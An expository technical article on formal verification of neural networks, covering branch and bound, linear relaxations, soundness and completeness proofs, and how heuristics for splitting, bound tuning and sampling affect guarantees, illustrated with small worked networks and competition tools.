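# Combining unverified heuristics with sound verification in machine learning assurance

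## What a neural network verifier does, and where heuristics enter

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a chosen set, including untested ones. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. Interest grew after researchers found that altering a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see can change the answer of an otherwise accurate classifier. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a car's vision unit that fails to recognise pedestrians. They add that adversarial training, which puts the worst such alterations into the training data, has only partly solved the problem.

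Many verification tools combine a heuristic with a sound procedure. The heuristic is a rule or learned model that guides the search, with no guarantee of being right. The sound procedure determines whether a property has been proved, and it never reports a false property as proved. If designers ensure that the heuristic affects only the search, a poor guess wastes time but never produces a false proof.

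### Queries and verdicts

A verification query consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the output must satisfy on all of them. The property is usually narrower than "the answer is correct", because people can only verify what they can formalise. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network.

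Robustness of an image classifier is the usual example. Take a photograph *a* that the network correctly labels "cat", and allow every image in which each pixel differs from *a* by at most a small amount ε:

C = { x : |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

The network computes one score per label and picks the highest, so the property to verify is that the score for "cat" stays above all the others throughout C. In *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) express this as a single number, the smallest gap between the correct label's score and any other label's. The network is robust around *a* if that gap is positive on all of C.

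Queries can also concern inputs other than images. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a set of networks that take five measurements of a nearby aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre. One property to verify is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2020) reduce all such queries to a common form. They encode any combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, joined by "and" and "or", in a few extra layers at the end of the network. The property then becomes y > 0 for a single output y, and the verifier must determine whether the minimum of y over the allowed inputs is positive.

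A verifier returns one of three verdicts: verified (it has proved the property), falsified (it has found a counterexample, an allowed input on which the property fails) or unknown. The literature writes UNSAT for verified and SAT for falsified because the standard query format describes a counterexample, so the property holds when no input satisfies the description. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared such tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules, which award ten points for a correct verified or falsified verdict, give none for unknown, and deduct 150 for a wrong verdict.

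Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but a "verified" verdict on its own comes with no comparable check.

### Why testing cannot prove a property

If the property fails on one millionth of the allowed inputs, a thousand random samples will miss the failure with a probability of 99.9%. Systematic sampling is also impractical in high dimensions. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, testing every combination of the lowest and highest allowed pixel values would take about 10²³⁶ images, and infinitely many inputs between them would remain untested. Bunel and colleagues write that a verifier must show that no counterexample can exist, which is more than showing that a search found none.

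A more sophisticated search can help find failures, but it also cannot prove that there are none. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from an allowed input and computes the gradient of y, which gives the direction in which y changes fastest. It takes a small step that lowers y, moves the result back into the allowed set if the step has left it, and repeats, usually from several random starting points. If y drops to zero or below, PGD has found a counterexample. Otherwise, the search may have settled in a local minimum while y is lower elsewhere, and PGD cannot rule that out.

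SobolBox, an entry in the 2026 competition, reports UNSAT without a proof. It samples the input set, refines the most promising points with numerical optimisers, and answers UNSAT if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox can miss a violation. The tool's own description in Ladner and colleagues' report calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

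### Why exact answers are expensive

Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The function is linear on each side of zero. Once we fix which side of zero each neuron's input is on, the whole network is a linear function, and minimising its output is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time.

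A neuron is unstable if its input is positive for some of the network inputs under consideration and negative for others. Unstable neurons make verification difficult because k of them allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs.

Could some ingenious algorithm avoid going through the combinations? Probably not in general, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard: a fast method for it would also be a fast method for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle. In the 3SAT problem one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a formula such as this one, from Bollig:

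(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄)

The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, and a negated variable r enters its clause as 1 − r. A clause with inputs r₁, r₂ and r₃ is computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. The three clauses add up to 3 exactly when the formula is satisfied. Since a network also accepts inputs such as 0.4, the construction includes a second expression for each input r, ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5, which is zero only at r = 0 and r = 1. Deciding whether some input makes the sum 3 and all of these expressions zero is therefore the same as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

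Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the first published version of this argument, by Katz and colleagues in 2017. The device meant to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. The repaired proof reaches the same conclusion, and the problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. They also show that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the unsettled neurons.

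They also prove that whenever a counterexample exists, one exists that is short enough to write down and check quickly. Proving that there is none is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes, and complexity theorists generally believe that some true statements of that kind have no short proof. These are worst-case results, so a verifier that uses heuristics can still work well on the queries people actually pose.

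### Relaxation and branch and bound on a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂

The property is y > 0. (The terms without a ReLU carry the inputs straight to the output, as residual connections do in larger networks.) This example can be solved by hand. ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ equals 0.5·|x₁|, and the x₂ terms simplify in the same way, so y = 0.3 + 0.5·|x₁| + 0.05·|x₂|. The minimum is 0.3, at the origin, so the property is true. No such shortcut exists for a network with a million neurons, so a verifier has to proceed mechanically.

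The first step is a relaxation: a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u, the common "triangle" relaxation replaces the bent line of the ReLU with the region between three straight ones:

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

A lower bound on y needs only lower bounds on the two ReLU terms here, because both enter with a plus sign. The crudest choice is ReLU(z) ≥ 0. Putting 0 in place of both ReLU terms gives

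y ≥ 0.3 − 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂ ≥ 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.25

A bound of −0.25 does not settle whether the property holds. It comes from the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the relaxation allows ReLU(1) to be 0, but the real network outputs 0.85 there.

Branch and bound handles such cases by splitting the query into pieces on which the relaxation is tighter. Here it can split on the sign of x₁. ReLU(x₁) is exactly 0 where x₁ is negative and exactly x₁ where x₁ is zero or more, so the first neuron no longer needs relaxing in either half.

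| Inputs considered | Lower bound as a formula | Its smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 − 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂ | −0.25 | inconclusive, split |
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 0.3 + 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂ | 0.25 | proved |
| x₁ < 0 | 0.3 − 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂ | 0.25 | proved |

The two halves cover all the allowed inputs and y is positive on both, so the property holds. The neuron fed by x₂ is still unstable, but its weight is too small for the slack to prevent the proof.

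*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the general loop with three replaceable procedures for selecting, bounding and splitting subproblems. With a counterexample check included, the loop runs as follows.

1. Take a subproblem from the list, which at the start holds only the original query.
2. Compute a lower bound on y over that subproblem. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
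3. If the bound is not positive, look for an actual input in the subproblem with y ≤ 0. If there is one, stop with "falsified".
4. Failing that, split the subproblem into parts that together cover it, and add them to the list.

An empty list means "verified". If time runs out first, the verdict is "unknown".

Designers have to decide how much computation to use for each bound. In *Beta-CROWN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared their fast bounds, computed on a graphics processor, with an earlier verifier that calls a linear-programming solver at every step. Both used the same rule for choosing splits. On 100 queries about a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour each, the solver-based tool averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36% of the queries. The tool with fast bounds averaged about 510,000 branches and 226 seconds and timed out on 6%. The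 hardware differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bounding method, but it does explain why current verifiers tend to compute many rough bounds rather than a few precise ones.

### Sound and complete are different properties

A verifier is complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample, given enough time. Completeness is separate from soundness. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. If a program reports "verified" after testing a thousand inputs, it always gives an answer, but some of its answers will be false.

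The use of "unsound" varies a little between papers. Bunel and colleagues apply it to any method that can only refute properties. That would include a falsifier, which searches for counterexamples and proves nothing when it finds none, even though it never returns a false result as long as it reports a failed search as "unknown".

A sound verifier can also be useful without being complete. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry that runs PGD and then computes bounds by two methods. If neither bound suffices, it returns "unknown" rather than splitting. On the small network above, a verifier that stopped after computing the bound of −0.25 would also have been sound but incomplete.

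One might expect that adding splits always repairs this. Wang and colleagues explain why it does not for CROWN, a bounding method that carries straight-line bounds backwards through the network until they reach the input. Change the example slightly, so that a single neuron receives the sum of the inputs, s = x₁ + x₂:

y = 0.3 + ReLU(s) − 0.5·s

The true minimum is again 0.3. After a split on the sign of s, the neuron is linear on the half where s ≥ 0, and y = 0.3 + 0.5·s is at least 0.3 there. But CROWN minimises over the original square of inputs and cannot use the condition s ≥ 0, so it includes the corner where s = −2 and returns 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. This bound is valid but too weak to prove the property, and no unstable neuron remains to split, so the procedure cannot prove the property even though it is true.

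Wang and colleagues fix this by subtracting a multiple of the split condition. Since s ≥ 0 on this half, y ≥ 0.3 + 0.5·s − β·s for any β ≥ 0. Setting β = 0.5 cancels the s terms and leaves y ≥ 0.3. They prove that branch and bound with this correction is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

### Where unverified guidance enters

A working verifier uses heuristics at four points, the first of which comes before any proof. Most tools begin with an attack, because a counterexample ends the query at once and an attack takes much less computation than a proof. SuperSimple uses PGD for this. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tests a fixed number of simulated inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property. Any allowed input with y ≤ 0 disproves the property, however the tool found it, so Bunel and colleagues consider heuristic methods sufficient for finding counterexamples.

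The verifier must next choose which split to make. On the small network, splitting on x₂ first would have given −0.20 on both halves, and each half would then have needed a further split on x₁, so reaching the same verdict would have taken four pieces instead of two. A large network may have thousands of unstable neurons, and trying them all would use up the available time. Verifiers therefore rank the candidates by estimating how much each split would improve the bound, using what Shi and colleagues describe as essentially a scoring function. When Wang and colleagues changed only this rule in their tool, the average number of branches on the same 100 queries fell from about 510,000 to 208,000. For activation functions other than ReLU, the verifier must also choose where to cut, because zero is no longer the natural place. Shi and colleagues compute good cutting points in advance and store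 them in a table.

The verifier must also choose which open subproblem to work on next. If the property is true, the order makes little difference, because the verifier must close every subproblem. If the property is false, a good order can lead to a counterexample early and let the verifier skip the rest of the search. Several of the older verifiers that Bunel and colleagues review have no particular policy for this choice and just work through the list.

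Least visible is the tuning of the bounds themselves. The inequality ReLU(z) ≥ 0 is one member of a family, ReLU(z) ≥ α·z, which holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for its two neurons, the small network satisfies

y ≥ 0.3 − |α₁ − 0.5| − 0.1·|α₂ − 0.5|

Setting both slopes to 0 gives the −0.25 found earlier. Setting both to 0.5 gives 0.3, the exact minimum, and proves the property without a split. In deep networks even the best slopes usually leave some slack, and no formula gives them, so verifiers search for good values of α (and of the multipliers β) by gradient ascent. Like PGD, this is a numerical search that tends to stop short of the best answer, but Wang and colleagues stress that every permitted value gives a valid bound, whether or not the search has converged.

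## Which guarantees survive a bad heuristic

A branch-and-bound verifier can use a gradient, a trained network or a random number generator as its heuristic and never report a false property as verified. The proof is short and needs three premises.

1. The parts of every split together contain all the inputs of the subproblem that the verifier split.
2. Every lower bound is valid, meaning that y is at least that large on every input in the subproblem.
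3. The verifier answers "verified" only after closing every leaf (a subproblem it has not split further), and it closes a leaf only when the lower bound there is positive.

### Soundness, by induction on the tree

On each leaf, y is at least as large as the bound and the bound is positive, so y > 0 for every input in the leaf. If y > 0 on every part of a subproblem that the verifier split, then y > 0 on the whole subproblem, because each of its inputs lies in at least one part. Repeating this step level by level up to the root, which is the whole set of allowed inputs, shows that y > 0 for every allowed input.

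The argument does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits, which leaf it worked on first or how it arrived at its bounds. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state in *Fast and Complete* that the search is sound as long as the bounding method is.

The definition of a sound analyser in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) covers counterexamples as well. If the analyser reports one, the property must really fail on some allowed input. The tree plays no part in that guarantee, because the verifier only has to run the network on the candidate before reporting it. Skipping this check would cause an error even on the small network

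y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂

with both inputs between −1 and 1. The corner where the crude relaxation gave −0.25 is not a real counterexample.

A split on the sign of a neuron's input always covers the whole region, since every number is either negative or not. Overlapping parts only duplicate some work, but a gap between parts invalidates the guarantee because it can contain a counterexample. For example, if the constant in the small network is lowered from 0.3 to −0.02, the property fails at the origin. If a faulty splitting rule then produces the parts x₁ ≥ 0.2 and x₁ ≤ −0.2, the lower bound on both is −0.02 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.03. The verifier closes both and reports "verified" without checking the strip between them, which contains the counterexample.

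The premise about bounds allows them to be arbitrarily loose, so a lower bound of minus one million is valid but useless. A bound even slightly above the true minimum can produce a false proof. Such a bound can result from coding errors, like the one *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes, or from the accumulated rounding errors that *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns about.

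A heuristic can make the verifier unsound if it is allowed to close leaves. If a learned model rates a subproblem as 99.9% likely to be safe, the verifier may move it to the end of the list but may not remove it. If time runs out with leaves still open, the smallest lower bound among all the leaves still holds for the whole input set. Wang and colleagues use this to turn their complete verifier into an incomplete one by stopping it early. On the original small network, a verifier stopped just after a split on x₂ would have proved y ≥ −0.2, which is a valid bound but does not settle the query.

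### What it takes for the search to finish

Soundness does not guarantee that the search ends. If the search splits on ReLU signs and the heuristic always picks a neuron whose sign is not yet fixed, each split fixes one more sign. In a network with n ReLU neurons, no path down the tree then has more than n splits, and the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves, whatever the order of splits. The network is linear on a leaf where every sign is fixed, so a verifier that computes the exact minimum there either proves the property on that leaf or finds a counterexample.

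The limit is too large to have much practical meaning. The smallest of the three image classifiers in Xu and colleagues' experiments has 3,172 ReLU neurons, and 2³¹⁷² has 955 digits. On the hardest queries about that classifier, their tool used about 97,000 branches on average and still timed out after an hour on 13% of the queries.

Bound propagation can also fail to solve the last leaves exactly, even after every neuron has been split. Earlier papers had usually assumed completeness, but Xu and colleagues found a very small network on which it fails. Two neurons receive the same input x, between −1 and 1, and the output is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The output is always 0, so the property y ≥ 0 is true. Splitting on both neurons gives four leaves, two of which are empty because x cannot be negative and non-negative at once. Bound propagation does not detect that they are empty. On the leaf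 where the first neuron is inactive and the second active, it computes 0 − x and returns a minimum of −1, so the verifier cannot prove the property there and has no neurons left to split.

Xu and colleagues prove that the search is complete if a linear-programming solver detects every empty leaf. As stated, that condition seems too weak, because their proof also assumes that bound propagation finds the exact minimum on every non-empty leaf. The earlier network y = 0.3 + ReLU(s) − 0.5·s, with s = x₁ + x₂, is a counterexample, since the half with s ≥ 0 is not empty and CROWN's bound there is still too loose. Their tool avoids the problem by handing subproblems to the solver once 12,000 are open. The solver tests whether any input satisfies the split conditions, as the theorem requires, and also minimises y under those conditions.

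Splitting on inputs needs a further condition. Suppose a heuristic always halves the range of x₂ on the small network. However often it does so, x₁ still runs from −1 to 1, and the bound on the pieces around x₂ = 0 never rises above −0.2. The search never ends, although the property is true and splitting x₁ and x₂ at zero would be more than enough to prove it.

The search ends if every dimension keeps shrinking. In a box with sides of length w, the first neuron's input is at most w where that neuron is unstable, so replacing ReLU(x₁) by 0 lowers the bound by at most w. The second neuron lowers it by at most another 0.1·w. The true minimum is 0.3, so the verifier closes every box with 1.1·w < 0.3. Halving each side three times gives 64 boxes with sides of 0.25, and all of them pass.

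Each cut must also remove a reasonable fraction of the side being split, because a heuristic that cuts ever thinner slices from one end may never make the remaining piece small. A designer who wants to keep an unreliable splitting rule can restore completeness by halving the widest side at, say, every tenth split. This kind of completeness is easy to guarantee but often has no practical value in high dimensions, because halving each pixel's range once in a 28 by 28 image already gives about 10²³⁶ boxes.

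The remaining difficult case is when the minimum of y is exactly zero. The search may then fail to prove y ≥ 0, which is true, because the bounds on the boxes around the minimum may stay slightly negative however small the boxes get. It may also fail to disprove y > 0, because the only counterexample may be a single point that it never tests. (This cannot happen if y > 0 is true on a closed box, since a continuous function reaches its minimum there and the minimum is positive.) In an earlier paper by Bunel and colleagues, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), the algorithm stops once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum are within a chosen tolerance ε of each other, which gives the minimum to within ε. The output at any allowed input is a valid upper bound, so heuristics are enough to find one. If the lower bound is still not positive when the algorithm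 stops, a sound tool has to return "unknown".

### Heuristics that choose the order

A heuristic that picks the next neuron to split, or the next subproblem to work on, changes only the shape of the search tree and the order in which the verifier explores it. For example, splitting the small network on x₂ first produces twice as many leaves but the same verdict.

The waste can be much larger. If twenty neurons, each with its own input, replace the neuron fed by x₂ and together loosen the bound by the same 0.05, a verifier that splits on x₁ first still needs two leaves. One that splits on x₁ last needs 2²¹, or about two million, because no bound becomes positive until that split. This is why verifiers spend effort on scoring the candidates, and why some learn the scores from data. With a time limit, a bad order can turn "verified" or "falsified" into "unknown", but it cannot turn "verified"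 into "falsified" or the reverse.

### Heuristics that choose parameters

A verifier can also use unverified guidance to compute the bounds. It has a formula that gives a valid bound for every value of a parameter within a permitted range, and a numerical search picks the value.

The inequality ReLU(z) ≥ α·z holds for every z when the slope α is between 0 and 1. If z ≥ 0, then α·z ≤ z = ReLU(z). If z < 0, then α·z ≤ 0 = ReLU(z). Xu and colleagues' method, now known as α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient steps and moves any slope that leaves this range back to its nearest end. The search does not have to find the best slopes. On the small network, the bound is already 0.05 with α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ still at 0, so the verifier can stop. Xu and colleagues allow 100 gradient steps for the first bound and ten for each later subproblem, and they stop early once the bound is positive.

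The range check makes this procedure sound, and without it the search would produce false proofs. For example, suppose y = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − 1.2·x for x between −1 and 1. The property y > 0 fails at x = 1, where y = −0.1. A search that could set α to 1.2 would cancel the two x terms, obtain an invalid lower bound of 0.1 and report the property as verified. The best slope within the permitted range is 1, which gives a bound of −0.1, the true minimum.

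Optimising the slopes cut the average running time of Xu and colleagues' tool on a set of easy queries from 587 seconds to 12. In a deep network, the slopes also affect the computed ranges of neurons in later layers, which determine how tight the later relaxations are. Optimising the slopes and ranges together can therefore give tighter bounds than a linear-programming solver that works with fixed ranges, even though the joint problem is not convex and gradient steps may reach a poor local optimum.

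Xu and colleagues' printed formula for the lower bound has a minimum over α where they clearly mean a maximum. A tool that followed the misprint would choose the slopes that give the loosest bound, so it would prove very little, but anything it did prove would still be true.

Wang and colleagues' method, β-CROWN, treats split conditions in the same way. Its correction subtracts β·s on the half where s ≥ 0 and adds β·s on the half where s < 0, and setting every β to 0 gives plain CROWN. A negative β would raise the result and break the bound, so again the tool only has to enforce a range, β ≥ 0. Wang and colleagues also let all the neurons in a layer share slopes and multipliers when the method computes their ranges, which leaves far fewer values to optimise. This sharing loosens some bounds but doesn't affect soundness.

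The multipliers also expose most empty leaves. Suppose that one split requires x − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires x < 0. No input satisfies both. Subtracting β·(x − 0.5) and adding β·x changes the bound by

−β·(x − 0.5) + β·x = 0.5·β

so the bound grows without limit as β increases, and it eventually becomes positive. The verifier can then close the leaf by the ordinary rule, with no separate judgement that the leaf is empty.

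Completeness requires more of the numerical search than soundness does. Wang and colleagues' proof of completeness uses the best values of β on fully split leaves. If gradient ascent stops after a few steps, it may leave such a leaf unresolved even though the property holds there. The problem in β alone is concave, so a search that runs long enough will reach the best values, but a badly tuned one can keep the verifier from reaching an answer that the theorem guarantees.

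### Heuristics that supply facts

A heuristic can make a verifier's result wrong when the proof relies on an unchecked guess. Let y = 0.4 − ReLU(x₁), with x₁ between −1 and 1. The property y > 0 is false, since y = −0.6 at x₁ = 1. Suppose a tool samples five random inputs, all with negative x₁, and guesses that the neuron is always inactive. It replaces ReLU(x₁) with 0, obtains y = 0.4 and reports "verified". The error comes entirely from the guess, since every later step is correct.

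Five samples will mislead the tool in this way in only one of 32 runs on average, and more samples would soon reveal the mistake. Sampling is less reliable on other networks. The neuron in y = 0.4 − ReLU(1000·x₁ − 999) is active only when x₁ exceeds 0.999, which is 0.05% of the range. The output at x₁ = 1 is again −0.6, but there is a 61% chance that a thousand random samples all miss the active region.

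The same guess, that the neuron is inactive, would have been harmless if the verifier had used it only to decide which case to check first. The verifier could have split on the neuron, proved y = 0.4 in the inactive case, and then found the counterexample in the active case.

Verifiers can still use facts about neurons and inputs if they prove them first, and the proof can take very little computation. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reuses the linear bounds that a verifier normally discards when they fail to settle a subproblem. On the small network, the crude bound is y ≥ 0.3 − 0.5·x₁ − 0.05·x₂. Any counterexample must make the right-hand side zero or less, and since x₂ is at most 1, that requires x₁ ≥ 0.5. The verifier can therefore cut the range of x₁ to the interval from 0.5 to 1, having proved that the inputs it removes are safe. On that interval, the first neuron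 is always active and the bound becomes 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.5, which proves the property without a split. Zhou and colleagues report up to 96% fewer subproblems with this kind of clipping on a benchmark of controllers.

#### Phase-fixing lemmas

Lookahead branching is another source of proved facts, though *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it mainly to choose better splits. The verifier tries several candidate splits, recomputes the neurons' ranges on both halves of each, and then undoes the trial.

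Suppose a later neuron has the input t = 0.1 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁. The crude relaxation gives only t ≥ −0.4, so the neuron may be unstable. A trial split on the sign of x₁ gives t ≥ 0.1 on both halves. The halves cover the subproblem, so t ≥ 0.1 throughout. The verifier can then record that this neuron is always active and never needs splitting, which Davis and colleagues call a phase-fixing lemma. The argument is the induction step of the soundness proof, applied to a neuron inside the network instead of the output.

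If the two halves had given t ≥ 0.1 and t ≥ −0.3, only the weaker bound would hold for the whole subproblem. The verifier may keep the strongest result from different trial splits, because each result holds throughout the subproblem. Davis and colleagues' theorem and pseudocode get this right, but their proof sketch takes the maximum of the lower bounds across the two halves, and a programmer who followed it would produce false lemmas. A lemma is also valid only inside the subproblem where the verifier derived it, so reusing it in another branch of the tree would be a mistake.

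Davis and colleagues use the lemmas in Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving. On a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, the lemmas cut the average time per solved query from 148 to 115 seconds. On a second benchmark, they did not change the number of queries solved.

They left the lemmas out of α,β-CROWN, the tool built on Xu's and Wang's methods, because they consider phase fixing unsound there. Their reason is that CROWN adapts each relaxation to the neuron's current range, so a narrower range can lead to a looser bound further on. This undermines the part of their theorem that guarantees the new bounds are never worse than the old ones, but it is less clear why it would make a lemma false. A loose bound on each half is still valid, and the weaker of the two is valid for both halves. If the tool's bounds are sound, the objection seems to be about whether the lemmas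 are useful. Still, leaving out a valid lemma only makes verification slower, so they were right to leave them out if they had doubts.

#### Sampled ranges

SobolBox, the competition entry with the openly unsound UNSAT answers, relies on an unproved output range that it gets by sampling. It gives this range and the property to Z3, a theorem prover, and answers UNSAT if Z3 finds no violation within the range.

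Z3 correctly concludes that the property holds if the output always stays in that range. But the range comes from a search and, in the author's own description, which Ladner and colleagues print, is an under-approximation of the true one, so Z3's soundness does not guarantee the property. On y = 0.4 − ReLU(1000·x₁ − 999), a tool of this design would find a constant output of 0.4 unless a sample happened to fall in the last 0.05% of x₁'s range. A gradient-based optimiser would not help, because the gradient is zero everywhere else.

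SobolBox's author, Sarthak Das, became more explicit about its unsoundness over time. *BoxRL-NNV* (Das, 2025) presents an earlier tool with the same structure, which draws 20 samples per input variable, or 100 for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network. It returned "holds" on 20 of 50 queries, and Das counts these as verified without qualification. The description of SobolBox in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) already includes the "unsound" label. The 2026 version also has a separate mode for binary inputs. This mode never answers UNSAT, on the grounds that a random search cannot prove that a property holds everywhere, but the same reasoning applies to the mode that does answer UNSAT.

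The competition's scoring does little to discourage such answers. The penalty for a wrong verdict is fifteen times the reward for a correct one, so an UNSAT answer gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. A false UNSAT usually loses points only if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

A tool can instead report how much confidence its samples justify. Suppose it samples n allowed inputs at random and uses the smallest value it sees for a neuron as the lower end of that neuron's range. If more than 0.1% of the allowed inputs gave a smaller value, the probability that all n samples missed them would be below 0.999ⁿ, which is less than 1% for n = 4,603. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) starts from a statistical result of this type and feeds the sampled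 ranges into CROWN-style bounds. It notes that the result limits how many inputs give values outside the range but not how far outside, and it adds theorems to bound the size of the error.

Their method certifies robustness to perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case methods, at a stated confidence of at least 99%. NNV, the Vanderbilt verifier, has a mode for large networks that gives the same kind of probabilistic guarantee.

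Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case verification is often too strict, because a single bad input counts as much against a network as a large unsafe region. This argument is reasonable for random disturbances such as sensor noise, but much weaker when there is an attacker, since a gradient-based attack is designed to find the rare inputs that random samples miss.

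## Choosing what to split: gradients, saliency and learned policies

A verifier can split a query in any order without risking a false proof, but a bad order can produce two million leaves where a good one would produce two. A splitting rule has to predict how much each candidate split would raise the lower bounds, and do it quickly, because a verifier may make hundreds of thousands of these choices on a single query.

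The most thorough rule is strong branching, a technique from integer programming that tries each possible split, computes a lower bound on both halves, and keeps the split with the best result. On the small network from the earlier sections, it would compute lower bounds of 0.25 on both halves for x₁ and −0.20 on both halves for x₂, so it would choose x₁. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) note in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* that strong branching is impractical for large networks. If all 3,172 ReLU neurons of a small image classifier were unstable, a single decision would take 6,344 bound computations. Most of the rules below are substitutes for strong branching that need less computation.

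### Splitting inputs by gradient

When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can split their ranges instead of the neurons. ReluVal, a tool that Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) present in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, halves the range of the input that most influences the output. The usual measure of influence is the smear score, which multiplies the width wᵢ of an input's range by the steepest slope that the output can have in that input anywhere in the current box:

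smearᵢ = wᵢ · max |∂y/∂xᵢ|

The small network is y = 0.3 + ReLU(x₁) − 0.5·x₁ + 0.1·ReLU(x₂) − 0.05·x₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so the slope of y lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in x₁ and between −0.05 and 0.05 in x₂. Multiplying the largest absolute slope by the width of the input range, which is 2 for both inputs, gives scores of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂, so the rule halves the range of x₁ first. Because the score includes the width, each cut halves the score of x₁, and after four cuts x₂ would have the higher score.

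ReluVal also uses its gradient bounds in a way that requires them to be correct. If they show that y can only rise as some input rises, the minimum must lie at the lower end of that input's range, so the tool evaluates the ends without splitting that input further. On the small network this happens after the first split, because y rises with x₁ wherever x₁ is positive. A wrong gradient bound could hide a counterexample here, whereas it would only waste a split if used for ranking.

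The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as combining a symbolic method for computing bounds with a search that refines intervals. ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, an earlier solver-based verifier, and in four hours it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled in five days. These figures don't measure the effect of the splitting rule alone, since ReluVal also replaced the solver with interval arithmetic, which takes much less computation.

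Another option is to approximate strong branching on the inputs. An earlier rule by Bunel and colleagues computes quick bounds on both halves for every input and picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound. This is feasible for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072. De Palma and colleagues also report that input splitting works poorly on large image networks. Verifiers for such networks split neurons instead.

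### Ordering pixels for an explanation

Sensitivity scores can also guide a search for an explanation. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes a tool that looks for a set of pixels that is enough to determine a classifier's label. If those pixels keep their values, changing the others by up to ε each cannot change the label.

VeriX processes the pixels one at a time. For each pixel, it uses a verifier to check whether the label stays the same when that pixel and all the pixels already in the free set can vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX adds the pixel to the free set. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation, and the counterexample shows how the label could change.

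The order matters because each answer depends on which pixels are already free. Suppose the label holds as long as

y = 1 − 0.9·d₁ − 0.4·d₂ − 0.4·d₃

is positive, where each dᵢ is the change to one pixel, between −1 and 1. If VeriX visits the second and third pixels first, it can free both, since y is then at least 0.2. Freeing the first as well would allow y = −0.7, so the explanation is the first pixel alone. If VeriX visits the first pixel first, it can free that one (y is at least 0.1) but neither of the others, and the explanation has two pixels. Both explanations are valid, and neither can lose a pixel, but one is twice as long.

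To keep explanations short, VeriX changes each pixel separately, for instance by setting it to zero, and measures how far the network's confidence in its answer c falls:

sensitivityᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c(x with pixel i changed)

It then visits the least sensitive pixels first. A poor ranking makes the explanation longer, but it is still valid as long as the verifier is sound. If the verifier times out on a pixel, keeping that pixel in the explanation is also safe. Wu and colleagues do not look for the smallest possible explanation, because methods that do are often too slow for images.

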